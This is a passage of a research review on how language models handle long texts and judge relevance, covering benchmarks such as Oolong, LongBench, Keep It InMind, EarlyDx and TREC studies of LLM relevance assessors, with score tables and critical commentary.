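Sandlund's October 2026 result suggests that a model doesn't need a long context window to do well on Oolong. Sandlund gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, one tool that fetched a stretch of the text and another that started a new copy of the model with whatever instructions the first copy wrote. No copy could hold more than 8,000 tokens.

Sandlund then trained the model on examples of dividing up the work. To count something, a copy of the model splits its part of the text in half and gives each half to a new copy, until the parts are small enough to read. The copies then add up their counts. If the order of events matters, as in variable tracking, one copy reads the beginning, notes what has happened so far, and passes its notes and the rest of the text to the next copy.

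| Model on Oolong's synthetic part | 10,000 tokens | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 | 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole text | 72% | 60% | 54% | 56% | 48% |
| Small model, trained to read in pieces | 61% | 54% | 56% | 46% | 47% |
| Same small model, untrained, whole text | 54% | 39% | – | – | – |

The small model trailed GPT-5.4 on short texts and was roughly level with it from 80,000 tokens, apart from a 9-point gap at 160,000. Each score comes from only 30 questions, so the margin of error is up to 18 points either way, and the results fit either a tie or a fairly large difference. GPT-5.4 ran at medium reasoning, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. Even so, it is impressive that a small model came this close when no copy of it saw more than a fraction of the text.

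Without this training, models made poor use of the two tools. Claude Opus 4.6 started so many copies of itself that a run of 100 questions cost Sandlund over $300, and its counts were still too high.

The small model's results on RULER show that a model can do well at lookup and poorly at aggregation. It found every needle at every length. On variable tracking, its score fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 64% at 320,000. When it had to list the most common words in a text, its score fell from 100% to 18%, because its method of combining partial lists lost information. Both drops are based on five questions per length, but they are large. Judged by the needle scores alone, the model would have seemed to read long texts perfectly.

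### What makes a search hard

Most tests become harder in several ways at once as the text grows. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) varies one source of difficulty at a time. In its main task, the model has to search a list of about 26,000 random words (128,000 tokens) for five consecutive words that are in alphabetical order. In the list "pear, fig, apple, grape, lemon, kiwi", for example, the only run of three is "apple, grape, lemon".

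In one variant of the task, the model had to find the longest run in alphabetical order, without being told how long it was. In another, the list also contained eight near misses, which were runs of five words with two in the middle swapped. The near misses were either scattered through the list or grouped around the right answer.

| Version of the task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
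|---|---|---|---|
| Find five words in order | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Find the longest run | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Find five, near misses scattered | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Find five, near misses grouped | 98% | 70% | 64% |

*All three models at a high level of reasoning, with 100 lists per version.*

Claude's score fell from 97% to 23% when it wasn't told the length of the run. A model that knows the length can stop as soon as it finds a run of five, but otherwise it has to compare every candidate with the best one so far. Finding the most important fact in a file also requires this comparison, so a reader can't stop after finding one serious problem.

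The near misses did even more damage, but only when scattered. Jain and Velingker suggest that near misses grouped together form a distinctive region, which the model can find and examine closely. In a company's files, near misses are likely to be scattered. For example, two hundred contracts might contain almost the same clause about a change of ownership, but only one lets the customer leave.

That comparison is limited, because scattered near misses lowered scores less when the words came from real documents. Claude's score fell from 61% to 49%, and GPT-5.4's stayed at 36%.

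The number of words also affected scores, independently of the number of tokens. With shorter words, 60,000 fitted into the same 128,000 tokens, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%. (It started higher in this comparison because it had a larger output limit.) A text's length in tokens is therefore only a rough guide to how hard it is to search.

Models most often failed because they ran out of room to reason, which also affected Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on Oolong. GPT-5.4 improved with more room, but its scores on the harder versions stayed below its score on the basic one. When models did give a wrong answer, even the first word was wrong, so they were looking in the wrong place rather than miscopying the right run.

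### From these scores to judgment

These tests arguably measure part of what the buyer needs, because recognizing that a clause matters is a kind of multi-hop reasoning. To see that the clause should stop the purchase, the buyer has to connect it to how much the customer is worth, how likely the customer is to leave, and the price. A model that can't follow a chain through a list of links seems unlikely to make these connections.

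A GraphWalks question gives the starting point and the number of steps, and a variable-tracking question gives the value to trace, so the relevant lines are determined before the model reads anything. The buyer's files might contain ten thousand facts that could each start a chain, and nearly all of those chains lead to nothing that affects the purchase. The model has to decide which ones are worth following. No test in this section measures whether it can, and a GraphWalks list couldn't be used to measure this, because without a question no link is more important than any other.

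Aggregation tests also don't require a model to choose which facts matter, but for a different reason. If the question is how many messages are spam, removing any spam message changes the answer by one, so every spam message matters equally. If the question is whether spam is the most common label, removing one message almost never changes the answer, so no single message matters much. Neither question depends on one entry far more than the rest, the way the buyer's decision depends on the clause in the company's files. A model could do very well on Oolong by giving equal weight to everything the question covers, but a buyer who gave the clause the same attention as a routine invoice could easily miss it.

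Oolong's transcripts require some selection, since most of what the players say is irrelevant to a count of dice rolls, but the question defines what to select. Another of Yen and colleagues' tasks comes closer to testing judgment. The model sees how an invented conference chair ranked earlier papers, along with reviews of each, and has to rank new papers as that chair would. It has to work out from the rankings what the chair cares about, which might be novelty far more than presentation. Learning what matters to someone is part of the skill, but here the model can learn it from a long record of that person's choices, whereas a company's files include no record of which facts turned out to matter in earlier purchases.

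The scores could still predict judgment if models that were better at one of these abilities tended to be better at the others. Yen and colleagues compared 23 models at 96,000 tokens and found that most of the state-tracking tasks correlated with one another and with tasks such as predicting a chess player's next move. The cups task correlated only weakly with everything else, even though it looks like a pure case of state tracking. So a high score on one long-text test is some evidence of ability on another, but not enough to rely on without testing the second ability directly.

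A low score is more informative than a high one. If a model loses track of adjustments at 50,000 tokens, a buyer shouldn't trust its figure for the company's total debt after years of loans and repayments, unless the model used a program to do the sums. If it can't tell which of two amendments came last, it may report a clause that is no longer in force. A high score mainly helps rule out explanations. If a model that does well on these tests reads the files and wrongly recommends the purchase, an inability to combine facts is a less likely reason for the mistake.

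The distinction matters in practice for Sandlund's method of reading in pieces, which works on Oolong because the question tells every copy what to count. Suppose a buyer used it on the company's files, and each copy had to report anything in its part that should stop the purchase. One copy would find the first of the two hidden debts, another would find the second, and each would correctly report no obstacle because either debt alone is harmless. Together the debts make the company a bad purchase, but no copy would have seen both. The first copy could prevent this by asking the others to list all debts, but only if it realized in advance that debts might matter.

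## What happens when the question does not name the relevant fact?

A question about a long text usually narrows down which parts could matter before anyone reads the text. Researchers can measure how much the question narrows the choice by replacing the full text with a tool for searching it. If the model does as well by searching for words and reading a few excerpts as it did with the full text, the question must have supplied most of the information the model needed to choose those excerpts.

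### Searching instead of reading

Belcak and colleagues made this comparison on three sets of questions about real documents. LongBench v2 has 503 multiple-choice questions about texts of 8,000 to about 2 million words. Loong has 1,600 questions, each about several financial reports, legal cases or academic papers. AA-LCR has 100 questions about sets of documents that average 100,000 tokens.

In one condition, the model received the question and the full text together. In the other, it could search the documents for words and read excerpts of up to 8,000 characters. Its context held only 16,000 tokens, so when it filled up, the model wrote notes and continued from those.

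| Test | Claude Opus 4.5, full text | Claude Opus 4.5, searching | GPT-5.6 Sol, full text | GPT-5.6 Sol, searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0% | 67.6% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| Loong | 70.1% | 79.3% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| AA-LCR | 65% | 84% | 82% | 83% |

*The Loong figures are average scores.*

One AA-LCR question asks for a ranking of industries, excluding broadcasting, by consumer-related infringements over three decades. The model narrowed its search from four documents to one report, searched it for phrases such as "infringement notices" and "Broadcasting", and then read 28 lines around the matches. On Loong, GPT-5.6 Sol read about 19,000 tokens of new text per question when it searched, compared with 170,000 when it was given everything.

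These benchmarks therefore test whether a model can find and combine passages that a question describes. They are weak tests of whether it can tell which passages matter, because a word search can rule out most of the text. Choosing search terms takes some judgment, but many of them appear in the question.

The searching models scored high enough on Loong and AA-LCR to show that most of those questions can be answered from a small part of the documents. The comparison doesn't show that searching is better than reading, however. On Loong, Claude wrote about 200 tokens per question when it had the full text and about 4,200 when searching, so some of its gain may come from working through the problem in steps. LongBench v2 is harder to interpret because the token counts suggest that models given the full text didn't always take in all of it.

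A test can be hard for people and still require little judgment about which facts matter. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that created the AA-LCR test, individual testers answered only 40 to 60% of the test's questions correctly on their first attempt. Every question was answered correctly by at least one tester.

Some questions are harder to answer by searching. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides 1,500 questions into those that depend on part of a text and those that depend on all of it. The leading models of 2025 scored 7 to 11 points lower when the answer depended on the whole text. Most of these questions still specify what to look for, such as the most frequent words. A request to find contradictions is closer to an open review, because it gives the type of problem but not its subject. Models averaged below 49 out of 100 on the tasks that involve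 contradictions, broken rules and spelling mistakes, and over 80 on retrieving and ranking passages. The two groups of tasks are scored differently, so these averages are only roughly comparable.

### Before the text, after it or not at all

Someone who knows the question before opening a file can skip most of it, while someone who learns it afterwards has to rely on memory or go back to the file. For a language model, how much this order matters depends on whether the text is still in its context.

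A model can use all of the text in its prompt, but the order of that text can affect how well it does so. Most language models process text from start to finish, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) found that models did worse on multiple-choice questions when the question and options came before the passage. The models could recall the options at least as well in that order, so forgetting them wasn't the problem. The paper attributes the worse performance to the options being unable to draw on a passage that came after them.

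*Lost in the Noise* (2026) recommends putting the question last, because models seemed to lose track of it when a long stretch of irrelevant text followed. That doesn't suit every model. In *Ref-Long* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B did better with the question after the documents, but the 70B version did better with it before them. *MGAL* (2026) tested models on filling in blanks throughout a document, and found that moving the instructions improved accuracy on blanks near them and reduced it on blanks further away. A tester who tries only one order may therefore underestimate a model.

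The timing of the question can matter much more when the text doesn't fit in the context and the model has to condense it. Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, to work with a context window of about 33,000 tokens. One version summarized its history whenever the window filled up. Another did the same but also kept a complete log that it could search. In some tasks the model received the questions before the material, and in others it received them afterwards.

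| Task | Questions arrive | Summaries only | Summaries and searchable log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on three questions in one session | Before | 38.1% | 46.9% |
| Questions about agent transcripts, stored as files | Before | 45.5% | 46.3% |
| Questions about agent transcripts, read in pieces | After | 45.2% | 46.1% |
| Exact values from a long list | After | 13.9% | 97.4% |
| Entries and counts from service logs | After | 6.6% | 95.3% |

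With summaries alone, the model did about equally well on agent transcripts whether it learned the questions before or after summarizing. The two arrangements differ in other ways, since the model could search the original transcript only when it was stored as a file. But many questions were about causes or changes of state, which a summary can preserve even if the model writes it before seeing the questions. Summaries rarely preserved exact values and log entries. They also sometimes lost relevant facts when the model knew the questions in advance. In the research task, the model summarized its history about 25 times per session and did better when it could recover lost findings from the log.

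Yang and colleagues conclude that the log's value depends more on whether the summary has dropped necessary details than on when the question arrives. A complete log is easy to keep, so this is useful to anyone who can ask follow-up questions. But the log helps only when there is something to search for. If a buyer asks for a general review of a company's files without mentioning customers leaving, the model has no particular reason to search for the clause that lets them leave.

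Without a question, the model has to decide for itself which facts matter enough to keep. While developing their method, Belcak and colleagues found that ordinary summaries of an agent's work tended to weight all facts equally and to overemphasize whatever the agent's history repeated. The notes that best preserved accuracy included a copy of the task, the next steps and the facts needed for them. A summary of the company's files written without such a task might well give more space to a harmless lawsuit with a hundred pages of letters than to one dangerous clause.

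### Facts that do not resemble the question

An assistant that remembers facts about its user between conversations usually keeps them in a separate store. When a new message arrives, software fetches the stored facts that are most similar to it in wording or meaning. For example, a user might mention a tree-nut allergy and, weeks later, ask for a macaron recipe. Macarons are made with almond flour, but the user didn't mention almonds in either message, so the software may not fetch the fact about the allergy.

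Li, Du and colleagues (2026) built 125 tasks of this type in *Keep It InMind*. Each has a personal fact, a direct question that asks for it, and an indirect question whose answer should change because of it. As in NoLiMa, the link between the fact and the question depends on outside knowledge, but here the indirect question doesn't reveal that there is a fact to find. The link came from public sources, such as guidance from American safety agencies, in 113 tasks, and experts checked all of them.

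The researchers placed each fact in the middle of a long series of conversations and held 38 more before asking either question. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered using six memory systems, each tested with a weaker and a stronger measure of similarity. For the indirect questions, the researchers recorded separately whether the fact reached the model and whether the answer took it into account.

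| What GPT-5-mini had to work with | Direct question correct | Fact reached the model | Indirect question correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact, placed next to the question | – | 100% | 84.0% |
| One of six memory systems | 76–100% | 0.8–12.0% | 3.2–14.4% |
| A profile of the user, always in its context | 98.4% | – | 68.8% |

*The last two columns concern the indirect question.*

The memory systems caused most of these failures. They had stored the facts and could usually retrieve them when asked for them directly, but they rarely did so when the question was indirect. As a result, GPT-5-mini usually did not see the facts and could not judge whether they were relevant.

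The result is less surprising because the researchers chose tasks that would be hard for this kind of software. They discarded 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact too closely resembled the question, judging resemblance partly by the weaker of the two measures tested. The stronger measure was not used in the selection, but it still retrieved the fact at most 12% of the time. The results show that the problem exists but not how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

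Searching more persistently didn't help. One system that could take up to fifteen steps answered only 4.8% or 7.2% of the indirect questions correctly, depending on the measure of similarity. Li and colleagues explain why with the example of a user who owns a cat and asks about lilies for a centerpiece. Many lilies are toxic to cats, but a search for lilies won't find the fact that the user owns a cat. The model would have to search for whether the user has a cat, and it won't run that search unless it first recognizes the possible danger.

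The profile is better evidence of whether the model can recognize which facts are relevant. GPT-5-mini updated this file of up to 200 lines after each conversation and always had it in its context. The model answered 98.4% of the direct questions correctly, so nearly every fact must have been in the profile. But its accuracy on the indirect questions was 15 points lower than when it saw the fact alone. The profile may have recorded some facts in too little detail, but GPT-5-mini probably sometimes failed to connect a fact to the question when it had to pick that fact out from others. The profile was also very short compared with a company's files.

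GPT-5-mini scored 84% when it saw the relevant fact alone, so at most 16% of the tasks failed because it lacked knowledge such as the danger of lilies. Some of those failures may have had other causes. The 84% could be slightly too high, because GPT-5-mini also graded the answers and the grading didn't penalize unnecessary warnings. With one memory system, the fact reached the model in 0.8% of tasks but 8.8% of answers passed, so a generally cautious answer could be enough to pass.

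### Suspecting that a record exists

A model might search its memory better if it had rough information about the contents. Suppose a user plans a trip to Carnival in Brazil, cancels it, and later asks what to expect there. An assistant that finds the plan but misses the cancellation will answer as if the trip were still on. *Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) tested whether models could tell, before retrieving anything, that a record like the cancellation might exist.

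The models saw only a summary of the memory store, which listed the number of current, replaced, canceled and expired records in each category and the names of topics such as "trip_plan", but not what the records contained. The researchers asked each of 148 questions about three versions of the store, for a total of 444 tests. For the Carnival question, the trip was still on in one version, canceled in another and absent from the third. The wording of the question couldn't reveal the answer because it was the same for all three versions.

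Each model estimated the probability that the store contained outdated information about the subject of the question. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen store with such information received a higher estimate than one without it, so guessing would score 0.50. The researchers also tested a simple program that measured how similar the question was to the names of outdated topics.

| Reader | Only replaced topics named | All outdated topics named |
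|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.85 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Name-matching program | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The program did nearly as well as the best model when the summary named every outdated topic. The test is then close to lookup, because a question about a trip resembles the name "trip_plan". The models had to infer more when the summary named only replaced topics, because canceling the trip then raised a count from zero to one without showing which plan the user had canceled. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 used this clue, but the two smaller models did not.

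Name-matching also worked less well when there were more names. In tests on replaced facts, the program's score fell from 0.92 to 0.74 when the list grew to 60 names. The scores of the two GPT-5.6 models fell by only 0.06 to 0.07, but Claude Opus 5's score fell about as much as the program's. This suggests that some models can judge which topics bear on a question better than a similarity measure can, at least when there are many topics.

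Poor record-keeping hurt every model the researchers tested on it. One memory system had marked 5,968 entries as out of date, when the correct number was about 102. A summary based on those labels lowered Claude Haiku's score on a larger set of questions from 0.82 to 0.71 and GPT-4.1 mini's from 0.73 to 0.60. Better judgment can't fully make up for mislabeled records. The experiment used 40 invented users and didn't test whether suspecting a cancellation led a model to find it or give a better answer.

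### Diagnoses that the notes do not state

Medical records allow a test without a memory system, because the model can have the whole record in its context. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses 154,834 emergency visits that ended in hospital admission. Models had to list the diagnoses using only information available at admission, such as test results, scans and medical history. The main results cover diagnoses that this information directly supports.

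The researchers counted a diagnosis as stated if all its main words appeared in the record, which was true of 43% of diagnoses. The model had to infer the other 57%, for example by recognizing a kidney injury from a blood test. The test set contained 6,975 visits. A clinician worked through 1,000 visits using the same written information.

| Reader | Stated diagnoses found | Unstated diagnoses found |
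|---|---|---|
| General models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 37–65% | 9–31% |
| Small medical models | 37–65% | 3–6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, trained on this task | 74% | 56% |
| Clinician | 45% | 48% |

*The range for stated diagnoses covers general and medical models together.*

These figures conflict with the paper's overall results, in which Claude Opus 4.8 found 83% of the supported diagnoses and the clinician found 68%. Even if Claude had found every stated diagnosis, it would have had to find about 70% of the unstated ones to reach 83%. The two analyses may have used different cases or different rules for what counts as a match. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the figures are at most weak evidence that models mostly copy diagnoses from the record while the clinician does equally well whether or not the diagnoses are written down.

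The records seem to be short, since the researchers capped training examples at 3,072 tokens, so length probably explains little of the difficulty. Missing medical knowledge is harder to rule out as a cause. The medical models did worst on unstated diagnoses, but they are far smaller than the general models, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether medical training helps.

Training on other visits to the same hospital greatly improved the small Qwen model, but some of the gain came from learning what that hospital usually records. The trained model still had an F1 score of 0.34 when given only basic details about the patient and the main complaint, compared with 0.51 on the full record. Learning these habits can't explain all of the gain, because a program that copied the diagnoses of the most similar earlier patient found only 8% of the unstated ones.

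A review of a model's explanations for 1,000 visits gives clearer examples of a model knowing medical facts but misjudging which ones matter. One patient with cirrhosis, a chronic liver disease, arrived at the hospital confused. The urgent problem was hepatic encephalopathy, in which liver failure affects the brain, but the model put cirrhosis first. In cases like this, the reviewing clinician found that the model described the disease correctly but misjudged which condition the visit was about. The paper suggests that the model treated frequent mentions as a sign of importance, because chronic conditions appear throughout a patient's history. The model had been given the recorded diagnoses, so the review doesn't show how often models make this mistake without them.

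The researchers also looked at six emergencies separately, including heart attacks, strokes and sepsis. Claude Opus 4.8 found 85% of them, and the clinician found 78%. But in a sample of 200 visits, the model raised an alarm in 46, though only 14 had one of these conditions on record. About a quarter of its warnings were correct, compared with 44% of the clinician's. Some of the other warnings may still have been sensible, because the records list only final diagnoses, not dangers that doctors considered and ruled out.

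## Do models rank information by relevance and importance as people do?

In one of the medical cases, the model described the patient's liver disease correctly but ranked it above the more urgent problem. Search researchers have studied ranking mistakes like this for decades, because a search engine that finds the right page isn't much use if it lists fifty worse ones above it.

### Scoring a ranking

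To score a ranking, researchers first need to know how good each passage is. A person called an assessor reads the passages that search systems return for a query and grades each one. A common scale has four grades:

- 0: The passage has nothing to do with the query.
- 1: The passage seems related but contains no part of an answer.
- 2: The passage contains at least part of an answer, but it may be unclear or buried in other material.
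- 3: The passage is all about the query and contains at least part of an answer.

A standard score for the ranking is nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain). It adds up the grades but gives less weight to passages further down the list. If $g_i$ is the grade of the passage in position $i$, the total for the first $k$ passages is

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

nDCG divides this total by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose three passages have grades of 3, 2 and 0.

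| Order of grades | Sum | DCG | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 | 3.00 + 1.26 + 0 | 4.26 | 1.00 |
| 3, 0, 2 | 3.00 + 0 + 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.94 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0 + 1.26 + 1.50 | 2.76 | 0.65 |

Moving the useless passage up to second place lowers the score only a little, because the best passage is still at the top. Putting the best passage last lowers it much more. But even the worst possible order for these passages, 0, 2, 3, scores 0.65, so a score of that size can be less impressive than it looks.

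### Models as assessors

Human relevance grades are expensive to collect. The best-known ones come from TREC (the Text Retrieval Conference), which the US standards agency NIST has run every year since 1991. Soboroff (2024) estimates in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that grading for a typical TREC search task takes about six contractors two to four weeks.

Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, tested whether a model could replace human assessors in grading passages for relevance. NIST's assessors graded the passages for 27 queries, and GPT-4o graded the same passages on the same scale. The researchers ranked 77 entries from 19 teams using each set of grades, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of entries that both rankings put in the same order, minus the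 share they put in opposite orders.

With nDCG over the first 20 passages, tau was 0.89, so the two rankings ordered only 5 to 6% of system pairs differently. The researchers concluded that a model's grades can replace human ones for judging how well systems do on average. Some companies had already partly switched. Microsoft has used models alongside human experts for most of the internal testing of its search engine, Bing, since late 2022.

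For a single query, however, the average tau was only 0.55, so about 22% of pairs were in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.77 with random sets of 9 queries, and many of the model's errors cancel out over 27. A buyer has one question about one company's files, so 0.55 is the better guide to how closely a model's ranking would match a person's.

GPT-4o was also more lenient than the human assessors. Out of roughly 330 passages per query, the assessors judged 172 unrelated to the query, while GPT-4o judged only 108 unrelated. This doesn't affect the ranking of systems much if it raises all their scores by similar amounts. GPT-4o also isn't wrong in every disagreement. One query asked why cancer rates are higher on the east coast, probably of the United States. An assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage, and GPT-4o gave it a zero. No second person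 graded the same queries, so the study can't show whether GPT-4o disagrees with people more than they disagree with each other.

Earlier models sometimes rejected more documents than people did. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), GPT-3.5 identified only half of the documents that assessors considered relevant. With one of the prompts in *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), the model rejected 44% of documents, while the assessors rejected 33%. Leniency therefore seems to depend on the model and the prompt.

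### Objections to replacing people

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalyzed the 2024 results and found that bad systems had made the agreement look better than it was, because almost any assessor can tell a terrible system from a good one. Among the 20 best systems, tau fell to 0.51, meaning the two rankings ordered about 24% of pairs differently. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since the best systems are close in quality and there were only 27 queries. But researchers mostly want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones, and the model's grades are least reliable for that comparison.

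One team also entered a system designed to exploit the grading. It collected the top results from 15 preliminary searches and had GPT-4o choose among them. The system ranked 5th by the model's grades and 28th by the assessors'.

A team could gain this advantage without intending to cheat. Clarke and Dietz simulated what would happen if every team used the grading model to reorder its results. Twelve systems then scored above 0.95 by the model's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the assessors'. Among the top five systems, tau was -0.40, so the model's and assessors' rankings disagreed about seven of the ten pairs. The reordering did consistently improve the systems' results by human standards, which suggests that the model is good at judging relevance, but it can't fairly evaluate systems that already use its judgments.

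Soboroff makes a more general objection. No system can score higher than the answer key, so if a model writes the key, a system with better judgment will lose points whenever it disagrees with the model. Human grades also set a limit, but Soboroff accepts that one because search engines are supposed to serve people.

The next TREC made grading harder by using queries several sentences long. One asked how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion, business and equipment. Assessors graded each passage from 0 to 4, mostly by how many parts of the request it covered. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compared these grades with 36 sets of automatic ones using kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The set that agreed most with the assessors, from the open model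 gpt-oss-120b, scored only 0.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.15 and GPT-5 scored 0.10.

Despite this, grades from a group of models and grades from the assessors produced similar rankings of the search systems, with the same two systems first and second. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that earlier studies in Portuguese also found that models and people graded individual documents differently but ranked systems similarly on nDCG, though not on some simpler scores.

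Researchers may be able to rank systems well without using a language model to judge each passage. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tested ordinary computer programs as graders on four years of TREC data. The programs' rankings of systems had a tau of 0.87 to 0.91 with NIST's. In three of the four years, this was within the margin of error of the results for Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. So although a high tau is good evidence that a grader can save researchers money, it only weakly supports the claim that the grader assesses relevance as people do.

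### On the right topic but no use

A passage can be on the right topic without helping to answer the question, which is the difference between a 1 and a 2 on the four-grade scale. In the 2025 TREC, a passage about college sport received the top grade for the request about sport and society because it covered four parts of the request. One system cited that passage to support a sentence about how COVID-19 disrupted training and sponsorship, but the passage doesn't support that sentence at all.

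Small models often rate passages as more relevant than people do. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on passages that TREC's assessors had already graded. The models graded 45 to 67% of passages too high and 5 to 12% too low. They often graded irrelevant passages as somewhat relevant, but rarely gave them the top grade. The models' confidence didn't help identify these errors, because it was about as high when they were wrong as when they were right.

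The models did better when they had to choose between two passages, at least when the order of the passages didn't change their choice. Yu and colleagues showed them each pair in both orders. In 24 to 45% of pairs, the model's choice changed when the order did. When it chose the same passage both times, it was right in 85 to 93% of cases. A tester could therefore swap the order to identify unreliable judgments.

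Yu and colleagues also designed a test to separate meaning from wording. They added one sentence to the start of irrelevant passages. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence explained that these orange fish keep getting bigger, without using the words "goldfish" or "grow". Another used both words, but only as an example of how words are grouped in text data. A third just repeated the query. Only the first sentence helps to answer the question, so only it should raise the grade. They found that the models' grades could be highly sensitive to wording and length. When they shortened a passage while keeping its meaning, its grade tended to fall. Larger models may be less affected, but shared words also helped models in the needle tests, so the weakness extends beyond grading.

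TREC also tests usefulness more directly, starting from the facts an answer needs instead of whole passages. For each request in the 2025 test, models drafted a list of facts, and assessors edited the list and marked each fact as vital or merely helpful. Assessors then checked 20 systems' answers against the lists. The best system fully stated only 39% of the vital facts.

When GPT-4.1 did the checking with the same edited lists, all 20 systems scored higher, with one rising from 37% to 50%. A model that checks summaries this leniently will mark a vital fact as present when a person would consider it missing or incomplete.

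### What survives in a shorter summary

All of these tests include a query. To find out what models treat as important without a query, *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* had 13 models summarize each document in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The idea is that a model with less space will drop the least important information first.

To check what each summary kept, the researchers had GPT-4o write questions that most documents of a given type would answer, such as who took part in a study, and merged those with the same meaning. Another model answered each question from the full document and split the answer into separate claims. A summary's score on a question is the share of those claims it supports. If the full answer is that the study followed 80 adults with diabetes at two hospitals for a year, a summary that mentions only adults with diabetes might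 support two of five claims and score 0.4.

Eighteen experts also rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5. The table shows how well their ratings agreed, as a rank correlation, where 1 means they all put the questions in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Type of text | Documents | Average length in words | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts | 90 | 10,837 | 0.60 |
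| Abstracts of medical trials | 200 | 290 | 0.46 |
| Related-work sections of papers on language technology | 185 | 459 | 0.26 |
| Discussion sections of astrophysics papers | 106 | 703 | 0.16 |

The models were very consistent. When a model summarized the same documents again, its ranking of questions had a correlation of 0.98 with the previous one, but summaries made of randomly chosen text reached 0.92, because averaging over many documents makes almost any method look stable. Agreement on individual claims is better evidence. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a model's repeated summaries agreed at about 0.75 to 0.80 on which claims to include. Models also tended to agree with one another, and two models from the same family were not consistently more alike than two from different families.

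Agreement with the experts was much weaker. The correlation between what the summaries kept and what the experts considered important averaged 0.24, barely above the 0.22 for randomly chosen text. The models' own ratings of the questions matched the experts' a little better, at 0.32 on average and 0.53 for GPT-4o.

The paper concludes that asking models directly doesn't reveal what they treat as important. This is roughly right for the weaker models but too strong for the best ones. The correlation between a model's ratings and its own summaries ranged from 0.12 to 0.56. GPT-4o's ratings also matched the experts' views much better than its summaries did (0.53 against 0.25), which suggests that its summaries didn't fully reflect the information it had about what experts want.

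Three of the paper's examples show where the differences lie. All scores are on the experts' scale of 1 to 5.

| Question | Importance implied by summaries | Model's own rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| What significant statistical results does the trial report? | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| What was the main treatment in the trial? | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| What broader field does the astrophysics study contribute to? | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

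All three physicians gave the statistical results the highest rating, and one said they are the main outcome physicians look for. Some of the astrophysicists thought the broader context was unimportant because an expert would already know it. The summaries emphasized the context and dropped the statistics, which might be sensible for a reader new to the subject. So the models may have been writing for a different audience rather than failing to identify what experts need. The researchers recommend telling a model what to prioritize, but this works only if the user already knows what is important.

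The experts' own disagreements also limit how closely any model could match them. Their average agreement across the four types of text was 0.37, so a model at 0.24 is closer to human performance than it first appears. But models also matched the experts weakly on medical trials and meetings, where the experts agreed more with each other. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and only the meeting transcripts were long.

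### Which facts reach a long answer

Summaries show what a model keeps from a text. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, studied what models include when they answer from memory. They collected documents about each question, had a model split the documents into separate facts, and checked how many of those facts appeared in the answer. Ordinary recall counts every fact equally, so they added a version that weights each fact by its importance. A model rates the fact's relevance $r$ and its salience $s$ from 1 to 5, and with equal emphasis on both, the weight is

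$$w = \frac{r-1}{4} + \frac{s-1}{4}$$

Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts in the answer divided by the total weight of all the facts. Suppose there are three facts about an actor. The role that made the actor famous is rated 5 and 5, so its weight is 2. A later role is rated 3 and 2, for a weight of 0.75, and a former school is rated 2 and 1, for 0.25. An answer that mentions only the famous role has an ordinary recall of 33% but a weighted recall of 67%. An answer that mentions only the later role and the school has an ordinary recall of 67% and a weighted recall of 33%.

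The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, on three sets of questions. Ordinary recall was 3 to 11% for biographies, 4 to 9% for a set of varied requests, and 30 to 44% for questions on 38 topics. The models did better on the few most important facts than on the full list, so in this respect they do seem to give priority to what matters.

But a model decided which facts were important, and the paper doesn't compare its ratings with people's. Models share many priorities, as the summaries showed, so the result could mean only that the six models agreed with another model. The two ratings may also overlap, because the instructions define both by how much a fact contributes to answering the query. That may be good enough for a user with a definite question, but it doesn't test whether models can judge importance without one.

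The paper's other main conclusion, that models are much better at avoiding unsupported claims than at covering the facts, holds for only two of the three sets. On the third set, which has questions about 38 topics, three of the six models scored higher on recall than on precision.

### Which arguments come first

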